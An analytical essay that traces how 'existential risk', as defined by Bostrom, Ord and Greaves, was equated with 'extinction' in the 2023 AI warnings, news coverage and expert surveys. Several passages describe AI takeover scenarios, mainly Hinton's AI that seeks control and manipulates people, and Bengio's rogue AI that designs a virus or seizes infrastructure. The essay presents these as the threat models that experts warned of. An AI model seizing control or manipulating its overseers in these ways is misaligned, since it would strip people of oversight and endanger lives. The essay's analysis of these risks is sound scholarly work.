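# "Existential risk" from AI in 2023 and its narrowing toward "extinction"

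## What "existential risk" meant before 2023

Philosophers defined an existential risk as a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced this meaning in 2002, in a survey of dangers including nuclear war, engineered disease and artificial intelligence. For two decades the term circulated mostly among academics and in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. In 2023, public warnings about AI brought it into newspapers and government documents. The best known was a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May, which used the word "extinction". According to a common account, "existential risk" then came to mean only extinction. How much it changed depends on what people meant by the term before.

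### The definitions

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity ("endurable" or "terminal"). Endurable risks included a stolen car (personal), a recession in one country (local) and the thinning of the ozone layer (global). Terminal risks included a fatal crash (personal) and a genocide (local). He reserved "existential" for global, terminal risks, which could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

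The word "permanently" in that definition excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom therefore left out a world war fought with conventional weapons, a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, and even a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade. For a single person, a "terminal" outcome could be severe brain injury or a lifetime in prison as well as death. So his grid already had a cell for individuals whose lives were ruined, the kind of case US Vice President Kamala Harris would call existential in 2023, though Bostrom did not use that word for it.

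His paper describes AI both causing extinction and taking control of the world. He called sudden extinctions "bangs". In one, a badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human) is given a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He used "shrieks" for futures in which an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a sliver of what would have been desirable. His examples include two involving superintelligence, neither of which requires that everyone die. In one, a similar machine takes over and pursues its faulty goals. In the other, a small group controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own values on the world.

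*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) restated the definition of an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Bostrom included "premature" because physics will end everything eventually, and a humanity that had achieved most of what it could by then would have succeeded. He accepted that "desirable" makes the concept depend partly on value judgements.

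Bostrom's reason for grouping extinction with disasters that people survive comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills 100%. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because only the second ends human history. Bostrom calculated that if a billion people can live on Earth at any time for another billion years, the future could hold at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Parfit's example covers only extinction, but Bostrom added that a surviving humanity that can never make use of that future has lost something of comparable size.

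The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave the shortest definition in *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020), which describes existential risks as "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He didn't need to list extinction separately, because it would destroy that potential. Ord, too, excluded disasters from which humanity could recover, including "new dark ages".

### Losing the future and surviving

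Later in the book Ord divided existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. Bostrom's 2013 list is longer and classifies the cases differently, but three kinds of non-extinction case matter most.

In an unrecoverable collapse, civilisation falls and some people survive, but their descendants never rebuild. Bostrom suggested in 2002 that people might not find enough coal, oil and ores to rebuild, because the first industrial societies had used up what was easy to reach, but he was not very convinced. By 2013 he thought we should expect people to rebuild even after a global thermonuclear war, so anyone who proposes a permanent collapse has to explain what would prevent recovery.

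Permanent stagnation is a wider category, and for Bostrom it includes unrecovered collapse. He measured it against "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. A civilisation that levels off a little above today's, or that collapses and recovers in an endless cycle, never reaches it. Ord also held that locking in the present state of the world could qualify, for instance if humanity irrevocably gave up further technology. This is the part of the definition furthest from what most people would call a catastrophe. Ord compared it to parents deciding not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may do lifelong damage.

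In a locked-in tyranny, a regime takes control of the whole world and has the means, such as advanced surveillance, to make revolt hopeless. Ord describes the general case as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". A locked-in tyranny differs from past tyrannies because it is permanent.

The table applies three senses of "existential" to four things AI might do. In the loose, everyday sense, a threat is existential if it endangers the survival of something, such as a company, a country or a person, or its ability to carry on as before.

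| Outcome | Original sense | Extinction only | Everyday sense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone dies | Yes, with one exception (below) | Yes | Yes |
| AI rules and some people survive | Yes, if the rule is permanent and destroys most of humanity's potential | No | Yes |
| A billion people die and civilisation recovers | No | No | Yes |
| A faulty algorithm ruins one person | No | No | Yes, for that person |

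The first row has an exception because Bostrom wrote "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than "human beings". If humans disappeared but left behind successors, perhaps machines, whose lives had the same kind of value, that would not automatically be a loss under his definition. The event in the third row would be among the worst in history, but it would still not meet the definition. Researchers call the danger of such an event a global catastrophic risk, a wider category for serious worldwide harm.

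Apart from the successor case, the original and extinction-only senses differ only on the second row. How much the narrowing matters for AI therefore depends on how likely one thinks the outcome in that row is. In 2002, Bostrom gave his shriek scenarios "substantial probability".

### Narrowing before 2023

Bostrom complained in 2013 that most discussion of existential risk had dealt only with extinction. This is weaker evidence of narrowing than it looks, because people can discuss one kind of existential risk without believing it is the only kind. Bostrom had also encouraged the emphasis. His 2002 paper has "Human Extinction Scenarios" in its subtitle, and in it he judged "crunches", in which humanity survives but permanently stops developing, much less probable than "bangs", in which it suddenly goes extinct. Extinction is also easier to explain, and Ord called it the most obvious way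 for humanity to lose its potential.

Better evidence comes from a 2020 guide to the terms that Michael Aird wrote for Convergence Analysis, a research group. Aird observed that people often seemed to say "existential risk" when they meant specifically extinction, and linked to two posts and a podcast as examples. He advised saying "extinction risk" in such cases and credited the advice to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), so the problem was familiar some years earlier. His three examples show that the habit existed among people who knew the literature, but not how common it was.

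Aird found that writers also used "existential" too broadly, applying it to disasters that would leave most of humanity's potential intact. He also quoted a paper on pandemics that gave certain outbreaks a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk", which confuses the risk with the catastrophe. Other researchers who tried to interpret that sentence came up with two readings, both of which took "existential" to mean extinction.

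The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that would later publish the pause letter of March 2023, had a looser definition on its website. The page, which the institute's *Our content* dates to 16 November 2015, covered the elimination of humanity, but also the killing of a large part of the world's population if the survivors could not rebuild society to current living standards. The второй case is close to unrecoverable collapse, but with a lower bar for recovery, since Bostrom measured recovery against everything humanity might achieve. The definition excluded tyranny and stagnation without mass death, so a person who learned the term there would have associated existential risk with mass killing, though not necessarily with extinction.

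The narrow sense entered American law on 23 December 2022, when the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act took effect as part of the annual defence bill. In the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, "existential risk" means "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Congress defined global catastrophic risk separately, as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide, so a permanent tyranny could fall only under that second term, if it fell under either. The drafting is not entirely consistent, since a third term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", requires only the possible failure of critical infrastructure or significant harm to civilisation. But the definition of existential risk itself is unambiguous, and it predates the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement by five months, so the extinction-only sense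 did not originate in that year's warnings.

The act called for a federal assessment of these risks, which the research organisation RAND carried out. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) opens with the statutory definition, then sets it beside Bostrom's, Ord's and one from a paper for the United Nations disaster office, which includes "the irreversible end of development". It interprets existential risk as involving more than deaths, including well-being and the stability of institutions, which partly restores the original sense that the statute had dropped. It does so partly because the meaning of extinction is itself disputed. Some researchers count humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain, and others disagree about whether minds uploaded to computers would count as a continuation of humanity. The report also lists "human disempowerment",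 which people could survive, among the possible consequences of AI.

### Was the term badly named?

The philosophers are arguably to blame for this, because "existential" suggests existence. Humanity would still exist if it were stuck forever at today's level of technology or lived under a tyrant. On this view, "extinction risk" already covers extinction, and the other cases need a separate name.

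The objection is also practical. Nearly everyone can agree that extinction would be terrible, the argument goes, but never reaching technological maturity looks like an enormous loss mainly to people who think it important that vast numbers of future people come to exist. Using one label for both could make the case against extinction seem to depend on that contested view.

Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, has some sympathy with the complaint about the word. But in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), she points out that it is a reason to choose a better word, not to drop the concept. People who make decisions about dangerous technology need a term for all the irreversible losses of similar size, whether or not anyone survives them. She also offers a defence of the existing word, on the grounds that the existence of a flourishing future is at stake in all these cases.

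Her paper also complicates the practical objection, because not everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible. Some philosophers doubt that it is bad to prevent people from ever existing, some give far more weight to suffering than to happiness, and some think humans harm animals so much that an early end to humanity would be an improvement. Many of these people could still regard a permanent worldwide tyranny as a catastrophe. The broad concept is more useful to them because it includes such a tyranny, which the extinction-only definition leaves out.

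### What remains unclear

The weak point in Bostrom's and Ord's definitions is the word "potential". One natural reading is the value of the best future that remains possible. Greaves tests this reading by imagining a dictatorship that controls the world and has only about a 1% chance of falling before humans die out. The best future would still be possible, so this reading wrongly implies that humanity would have lost no potential.

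She concludes that "potential" has to mean something like expected value: the value of each possible future, multiplied by its probability and added up. In simplified form, an event is an existential catastrophe if

*expected value lost through the event > α × expected value lost if humanity ended at once, painlessly*

where α is a large fraction. Greaves thinks 90% or 50% would be reasonable and accepts that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity's future is now worth 100 and immediate extinction would make it worth 0. Under the dictatorship there is a 99% chance of a future worth 2 and a 1% chance of escape to one worth 100. The new expected value is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.98. The loss is about 97, which passes either threshold.

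This raises the question of which probabilities to use. In another of Greaves's cases, AI makes a dictatorship permanent, but only the inner circle knows, and everyone else still hopes it will end. If the public later finds out, it will expect a much worse future than it did before. Greaves wants to count the takeover, not the discovery, as the catastrophe. She therefore asks what an event would cause, given the evidence available beforehand, and ignores what it would merely reveal.

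Permanence also needs separate treatment, because a loss of value could be as great as that from extinction without being permanent. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people in the 21st century, all of them in torment, after which life returns to normal by 2200. To keep the focus on the cases that worry people in practice, she adds permanence as a condition and arrives at "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". She does not present the argument as conclusive, and it depends on extinction being extremely bad, since other losses are measured against it.

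Applying her definition to an AI takeover that leaves people alive requires guessing, at minimum, how well they would live under it and how likely they would be to get free. Whether anyone is left alive is a much simpler question, which may be part of why the narrow definition appeals to people who have to write laws.

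## How the warnings of 2023 were worded and reported

The first of the year's big public warnings about AI, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), contains neither "existential" nor "extinction" in its main text. In the letter, dated 22 March, the nonprofit asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. "Existential" appears only in the titles of two papers in a footnote and in the names of research centres where some signatories worked.

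The letter's case for a pause rests on four questions. The first two are about propaganda and job losses. The third is about building nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the fourth is "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Permanently losing control could be an existential catastrophe in the original sense even if everyone survived. "Replace us" comes closer to extinction, but machines could also replace people without killing them.

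According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several nonprofits. The institute had long defined existential risk on its website, so the drafters knew the term. They may not have needed it in a letter that also dealt with propaganda and jobs.

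Journalists added the phrase "existential threat" to warnings that didn't contain it. Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023) described the signatories of a letter as concerned that AI might be "an existential threat to mankind". Some of them did think so, but the letter doesn't use the phrase.

### Hinton and Bengio

The Reuters article was about Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI. He had just left Google to speak about the technology's risks. "I'm in the camp that thinks this is an existential risk," he said on 5 May, though he thought a pause "utterly unrealistic". Reuters did not define the term. Two days earlier, at a conference Brown covered in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton had described the outcome he feared.

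His scenario begins with someone giving AI systems the ability to set their own subgoals. Such a system would quickly work out that more control helps it achieve its other goals. A machine much smarter than people could manipulate them into acting for it, so it wouldn't need robots. It might then keep people "around for a while" to run the power stations, "but after that, maybe not".

Hinton was therefore describing a takeover, with extinction as a possible later stage. The takeover would itself be an existential catastrophe in the original sense if it was permanent and cost humanity most of its potential. In the narrow sense, the catastrophe would happen only if everyone later died. Journalists reported different stages. *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023), in Fortune, referred to an "existential risk to humanity" from systems that could "take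 over the planet". By June, Mannie (2023) reported for Global News that both Hinton and Bengio were warning that AI could "wipe out humanity".

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a post from May, Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton, called loss of control "an important case of existential risk from AI". He defined a potentially rogue AI as one that could be "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans", possibly endangering societies and "even our species". His examples differ in how many people die. In one, somebody asks an AI to fix climate change and it designs a virus that decimates the population, because the instructions were unclear about harm and humans are the main obstacle. In another, an AI turns most of the planet into computing infrastructure, which could destroy humanity as a side effect.

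Bengio also considered a remedy that some people had discussed, a global dictatorship with constant surveillance of every citizen. He rejected it because he expected such a government to concentrate on keeping its power. In the original sense of the term, a permanent dictatorship of that kind could itself be an existential catastrophe. Someone who uses the term only for extinction can still object to the dictatorship, but not by calling it an existential catastrophe.

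Bengio's main word in June was "catastrophic". In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he applied it to mass death and also to outcomes in which "human rights and democracy are severely hurt". He called the survival of humanity "a low bar" and wrote of "catastrophes or worse, extinction". His use of the word is wider than the original sense of existential risk, since a country or even the world can lose its democracy and get it back.

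The difference matters for anyone who wants to put a number on the danger. Bengio suggested a poll on four probabilities, combined as

*risk = P<sub>A</sub> × [1 − (1 − P<sub>B</sub>) × (1 − P<sub>C</sub>)] × (1 − P<sub>D</sub>)*

P<sub>A</sub> is the chance that within ten years we will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. If we do, P<sub>B</sub> is the chance that someone deliberately gives it a catastrophic goal, and P<sub>C</sub> is the chance that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. P<sub>D</sub> is the chance that existing defences would protect us if either happened. The square bracket gives the probability of at least one of B and C, treating them as independent. Someone who put A, B and C at 50% each and D at 80% would get 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 7.5%. This is a probability of catastrophe in Bengio's wide sense,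 and reporting it as a probability of extinction would be a mistake.

In October 2025 both men signed a Future of Life Institute call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The concerns it lists range from disempowerment and loss of control to possible human extinction.

### The extinction statement

On 24 May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Their joint account of the meeting, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Existential threats come last, which suggests that they were considered the worst, but the account does not explain whether they involved everyone dying, an AI takeover or something else.

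Six days later the same three executives, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, signed a statement that used a plainer word, "extinction". Its full text, given in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), is "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hinton and Bengio also signed, as did Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Other signatories included a former president of Estonia, AI professors from Chinese universities, and researchers on pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons. Meta's leaders did not sign. Roose's New York Times story, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), reported more than 350 signatories.

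Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was only 22 words long because he wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about the specific risks or what to do about them. He said "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their worries only in private.

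The statement's brevity attracted signatures but left its meaning vague. The text includes no mechanism, probability or timeframe for extinction. One person could sign it with a rogue superintelligence in mind, and another with a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus.

When the organisers announced the statement online, they hoped it would bring "AI x-risk" further into the range of views that people can respectably discuss. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, so they used the broad term with readers who knew the field and "extinction" in the text for everyone else. That difference is not in itself narrowing, but Hendrycks's remarks in the press release are a little more suggestive. He listed "disempowerment" with misinformation and malicious use as an immediate risk, and contrasted these with the "threat to human existence" from future AI. A future in which people survive but have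 permanently lost power to machines fits neither category.

The New York Times headline quoted "Risk of Extinction", but Roose's opening sentence was about "an existential threat to humanity". He did not define the two phrases separately, so a reader new to the subject would reasonably conclude that they meant the same thing. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* used "extinction" in both its headline and its first line. *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI*, on the website of the Philadelphia public radio station WHYY, opened with the need to stop AI models before they "take control over humans or destroy the world". People could survive AI taking control, so WHYY's opening was broader than the statement it reported.

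The security expert Bruce Schneier, who had signed the statement, was surprised by the coverage. On 1 June, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he quoted the New York Times and BBC headlines and wrote, "I actually don’t think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He thought the risk was similar to those of pandemics and nuclear war, which deserved serious attention without panic, and had read the statement that way. He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" instead of the comparison.

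The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war suggests something less than extinction, which may help explain how Schneier missed that word, the fifth in a 22-word statement. Many people who fear pandemics and nuclear war don't expect either to kill everyone, and even Bostrom thought humanity would probably rebuild after a global nuclear war. The statement also compares priorities, whereas the headline of the center's own press release, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", compares the sizes of the risks. Schneier was one of more than 350 signatories, and there is no good way to tell how many others read the statement as he did. Some signatories of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter also hedged afterwards. A long list of names shows that people were willing to endorse a text, but it is weaker evidence that each of them expected the outcome it described.

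### The words in government

Sunak responded within days, saying people would be concerned by reports that AI posed "an existential risk like pandemics or nuclear wars", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. STV's headline writer changed his "existential risk" to "extinction", the reverse of Roose's change in the New York Times from the signatories' "extinction" to "existential threat".

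On 12 June António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters that scientists and experts had called AI "an existential threat to humanity", as serious as nuclear war (transcript in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). When a journalist asked for his own assessment, he described a different worry, "the possible removal of human agency", and spoke of avoiding "a monster that nobody will be able to control". He didn't say whether he meant a permanent loss. If he did, his description fits the original sense of "existential risk" better than the narrow sense of extinction.

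Sunak put extinction and loss of control side by side on 26 October. In the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), after discussing weapons, terrorism and crime, he said that in the "most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could "lose control of AI completely". He then quoted the extinction statement, introducing it with "Indeed", as if the two described one danger. He added that people did not need to be "losing sleep" over it and that some experts thought it would never happen. The headline of The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) left out most of that caution and presented the comparison with pandemics as Sunak's own warning.

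A week later, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park and agreed on a text, published by the UK Government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It contains neither "existential" nor "extinction". Its strongest phrase is "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and the governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They also mentioned "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is about as close as they came to Hinton's scenario. A commenter under *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, an online post, graded the wording "maybe B+" but noted that it did not mention an AI takeover or the death of everyone. Both the United States and China had to accept the text, and "catastrophic" may have been the strongest word all the governments could accept.

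| Date in 2023 | Source of the warning | Words used | Outcome described | Restated as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 March | Pause letter | "loss of control of our civilization" | Loss of control, or machines replacing people | "existential threat to mankind" (Reuters) |
| 3–5 May | Hinton | "existential risk" | Takeover, then perhaps extinction | "take over the planet" (Daniel); "wipe out humanity" (Mannie) |
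| May–June | Bengio | "existential risk", then mainly "catastrophic" | Anything from ruined democracy to extinction | "wipe out humanity" (Mannie) |
| 24 May | Sunak and three AI companies | "existential threats" | None given | No restatement found here |
| 30 May | Extinction statement | "extinction" | Extinction, by no stated route | "existential threat" (Roose, Guterres) |
| 12 June | Guterres | "existential threat" | Loss of human agency | No restatement found here |
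| 26 October | Sunak | "extinction", in a quotation | Complete loss of control | "Human extinction risk" (The Independent) |
| 1–2 November | Bletchley Declaration | "catastrophic" | Serious harm of unstated extent | Short of takeover or extinction (online comment) |

Journalists and politicians here swapped "existential" and "extinction" in both directions, mostly as if they were synonyms, with no steady shift from the first to the second. This could still narrow the term for newcomers, because someone who first encounters "existential threat" in a story about extinction will probably take it to mean extinction. But none of these speakers argued for the narrow meaning, and several described outcomes that don't fit it.

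### Two complaints about "extinction"

Some people who take AI risk seriously dislike the word "extinction" because it leaves out takeovers that people survive. In one online discussion, a participant objected to the fixation on everyone dying, since it is unclear whether an AI takeover would kill everyone. The participant wanted a short term that covered both a billion deaths and humanity's loss of control over its future. Another suggested "existential catastrophe", which is only partly right because a billion deaths followed by recovery would not meet Bostrom's definition. A third admitted to saying "extinction-level" when the listener might not know what "existential" meant. This is an understandable compromise, but it helps spread the narrow meaning.

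The omission affects what critics think they have to refute. In *Existential Risk?*, his reply to the extinction statement, the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". This addressed the claim the signatories had made. But killing every human is harder than taking control from them, so someone could agree with Ng about extinction and still think a permanent takeover likely enough to worry about.

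The philosopher Émile Torres has nearly the opposite complaint, that "extinction" makes the concern sound more ordinary than it is. Torres (2023) distinguished three meanings of the word in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*. In "terminal" extinction, *Homo sapiens* disappears forever. In "final" extinction, we also leave no successors. In "normative" extinction, we leave successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

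Most people who hear "human extinction" think of the terminal kind. Torres argued that many prominent signatories belong to a group of overlapping movements whose members ultimately care only about the other two. These movements include transhumanism, which seeks to use technology to move beyond present human biology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. On this view, the disappearance of our species could be a success if conscious, flourishing digital beings replaced us. But it would be a disaster if an AI killed everyone to make paperclips, because the AI's future would be worthless, even though it would technically be our successor. Torres concluded that the extinction statement "conceals a secret". A Jacobin (2025) article repeated the charge in stronger terms, attributing "human extinctionist preferences" to many Silicon Valley leaders.

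Torres is right that Bostrom's definition allows for non-human successors, and quotes Ord's view that preserving humanity forever as it is now might "squander our legacy". A member of the public who supported the extinction statement might be surprised that some philosophers would count a permanent refusal to transform ourselves as an existential catastrophe.

The argument that this explains the statement is weaker. Torres accepted that not all signatories hold these views, and relied partly on an estimate that at least 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funding came from these movements. The people in the article who most clearly favor replacement are the roboticist Hans Moravec, the philosopher Derek Shiller and Google's co-founder Larry Page, and Torres did not identify any of them as a signatory. A definition that allows for good successors also does not imply indifference to whether people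 are killed, since a transhumanist can hope that humans will someday choose to become something else and still be horrified at the idea of a machine killing everyone.

Most of the 2023 warnings were about an uncontrolled AI that kills everyone. Torres and the people Torres criticises would both want to prevent that, so their dispute makes little practical difference there. They disagree about a future in which *Homo sapiens* gradually dies out and leaves behind machines or altered humans whose lives go well. People on either side of that disagreement could have signed the same 22-word statement.

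## What press counts and surveys show

Finding out how common each meaning was requires a count, because examples of people swapping "existential" and "extinction" can't show it. Nerlich (2023) made an early attempt in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* on 8 June 2023, nine days after the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. She searched the news database Nexis for articles containing "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence", and found more than 2,000 in English since 2005. About 200 were in UK newspapers, the earliest from 2007. The number began to climb around 2017, so some newspaper readers had met the phrase well before the warnings of 2023.

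The count is rough. It leaves out "existential threat", the form that Reuters, the New York Times and António Guterres used. It is also a raw number of articles, not adjusted for total newspaper coverage of AI, which was growing too.

More importantly, counting a phrase shows how often people used it, not what they meant. Nerlich's own examples vary a good deal. In 2015 the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt warned that fairly simple programs could become "an existential risk" when run at scale, and compared them to Ebola and HIV. In 2017 Elon Musk called AI "a fundamental existential risk for civilisation", and a civilisation can end while people survive. In a phrase count, each of these is one hit, the same as an article about human extinction.

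Nerlich quotes the journalist Andy Martin, who wrote in The Independent on 1 January 2022 that "existential" used to refer to personal angst but had already become "synonymous with the fate of the planet as a whole". He summed this up as a move "from nervous breakdown to social collapse", but didn't think the word had come to mean extinction.

To test the narrowing properly, researchers could take a random sample of sentences in which journalists at the same outlets applied "existential risk" or "existential threat" to AI, half from before May 2023 and half from after. Two people who can't see the dates would sort each sentence by meaning: extinction only, the original sense, the everyday sense, or unclear. If the extinction group is a much larger share of the later sentences, the term narrowed. No published study appears to have done this.

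### The nearest studies

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund compared AI news from the six months before and six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites based in the US, the UK and India, and used software to label the "semantic frames" in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. A frame is a type of situation with roles for the people and things involved. The verb "warn", for instance, evokes a Warning frame, with roles for the speaker and the topic. Labelling frames lets researchers count kinds of statement instead of single words.

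Danger-related frames rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all frames, and the Warning frame became three times as common. Two annotators read 400 sentences containing danger-related frames, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other's figures were 31% and 67.5%.

This is good evidence that the tone became more alarmed. It is much weaker evidence about meaning, because the annotators used a single category for existential risks, "danger to humanity" and extinction. That category grew from 23 sentences to 33 for one annotator and from 21 to 35 for the other. Mentions of other dangers grew faster, so its share of the sentences presenting AI as a danger fell from about a third to about a quarter, though the samples are too small to conclude much from that drop. Warnings that named no particular harm roughly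 doubled. The articles end on 31 May 2023, a day after the extinction statement, so they can't show what the statement changed.

Horváthová's (2025) master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, has a similar cut-off. She searched UK newspapers for the six months to 30 May 2023 and kept 196 of 423 articles as relevant. Her search terms included "existential risk", "existential threat", "extinction", "doomsday", "rogue" and "singularity". She counted human extinction, AI taking control of people, and autonomous weapons as existential risks, though autonomous weapons need not threaten humanity as a whole. She was studying who promoted these ideas and whose interests they served, so she had no reason to separate the senses of the term.

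She analysed only five of the articles closely, using a method that depends heavily on the researcher's judgement. She is open about her left-wing politics and her opposition to the focus on distant, abstract outcomes of AI. Her most useful finding here depends little on her method or her politics. Most of the 196 articles mentioned existential risk only in passing, and the five she chose tended to quote an influential person on the danger but say little about how it might happen. If that is typical, anyone who ran the test described above would have to mark many sentences as unclear, and the term may not have had a settled meaning in the newspapers that could narrow.

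Academic papers are no easier to count by the term they use. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, but their search accepted any of "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction".

### A 5% chance of what?

Surveys are more informative because readers can compare the exact question with the headlines. In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some respondents how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 who answered, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

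"Disempowerment" includes an AI takeover that people survive, so this wording is close to the original sense of existential risk, although the question didn't use that term. Press coverage soon dropped disempowerment. Gizmodo ran the headline *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, and The Independent ran *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*, though its article did mention "other extremely bad outcomes". IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) gave 5% as the "average estimate" for human extinction. This also leaves out disempowerment, and the word "average" could lead readers to mistake the median for the much higher mean.

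Leaving out permanent disempowerment changes the result. A researcher who thought extinction had a 1% chance and permanent disempowerment a further 4% would have answered 5%, which was the median. If people answered consistently, the median for extinction alone could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to 5%.

Grace and colleagues, like the journalists, shortened the outcome to human extinction, both in the heading for these results, "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?", and in a table caption in the preprint. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey, described the finding a little more carefully as a 5% chance of "something like human extinction". Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a broader phrase, reporting that roughly 40% of respondents saw more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes", which could cover much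 milder events than the ones in the question.

Subtracting a bit for disempowerment would not give a reliable figure for extinction, because the answers were sensitive to wording in ways that are hard to justify. Grace and colleagues asked another 661 respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Any such outcome would also count under the broader question, so its probability should be no higher. Yet the median was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. The two questions went to different people, chosen at random, and many of them probably picked round numbers. Still, the only reliable way to learn what people think about extinction is to ask about it separately.

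The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this. From June to October 2022 they asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, about threats including nuclear weapons, disease and AI. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the results for all causes by 2100 were:

| Group | Median chance of catastrophe | Median chance of human extinction |
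| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialists | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The specialists rated a catastrophe more than three times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters rated it nine times as likely. A journalist who treated the two words as synonyms could make either group sound much more or less worried than it was. Grace and colleagues give the tournament's medians for extinction caused by AI as 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Their own survey's figure was 5%, but the gap between the 3% and the 5% may not come from the word "disempowerment", because the respondents, dates and time limits also differed.

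The tournament's two main outcomes didn't include existential catastrophe in the original sense, despite the tournament's name, probably because extinction is much easier to judge. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, an article about the forecasts, described existential risks as a threat to "humanity as a species, rather than to individuals". That description excludes the ruin of one person's life but leaves unclear whether the species has to die out.

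*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up in April and May 2023, for which the organisers recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. The two groups disagreed strongly about the chance of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The organisers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, including extinction and very low self-reported well-being.

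### One person's numbers

Survey results may differ because different people took part. Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making language models do what people intend, avoided this problem in April 2023 by publishing his own separate estimates for several outcomes. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces them. "Powerful AI" here means AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

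| Outcome | Christiano's estimate | Is it extinction? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% | Not necessarily |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, from any cause | 20% | Not necessarily |
| AI takes over, at once or later | 22% | Not necessarily |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | Only in some cases |

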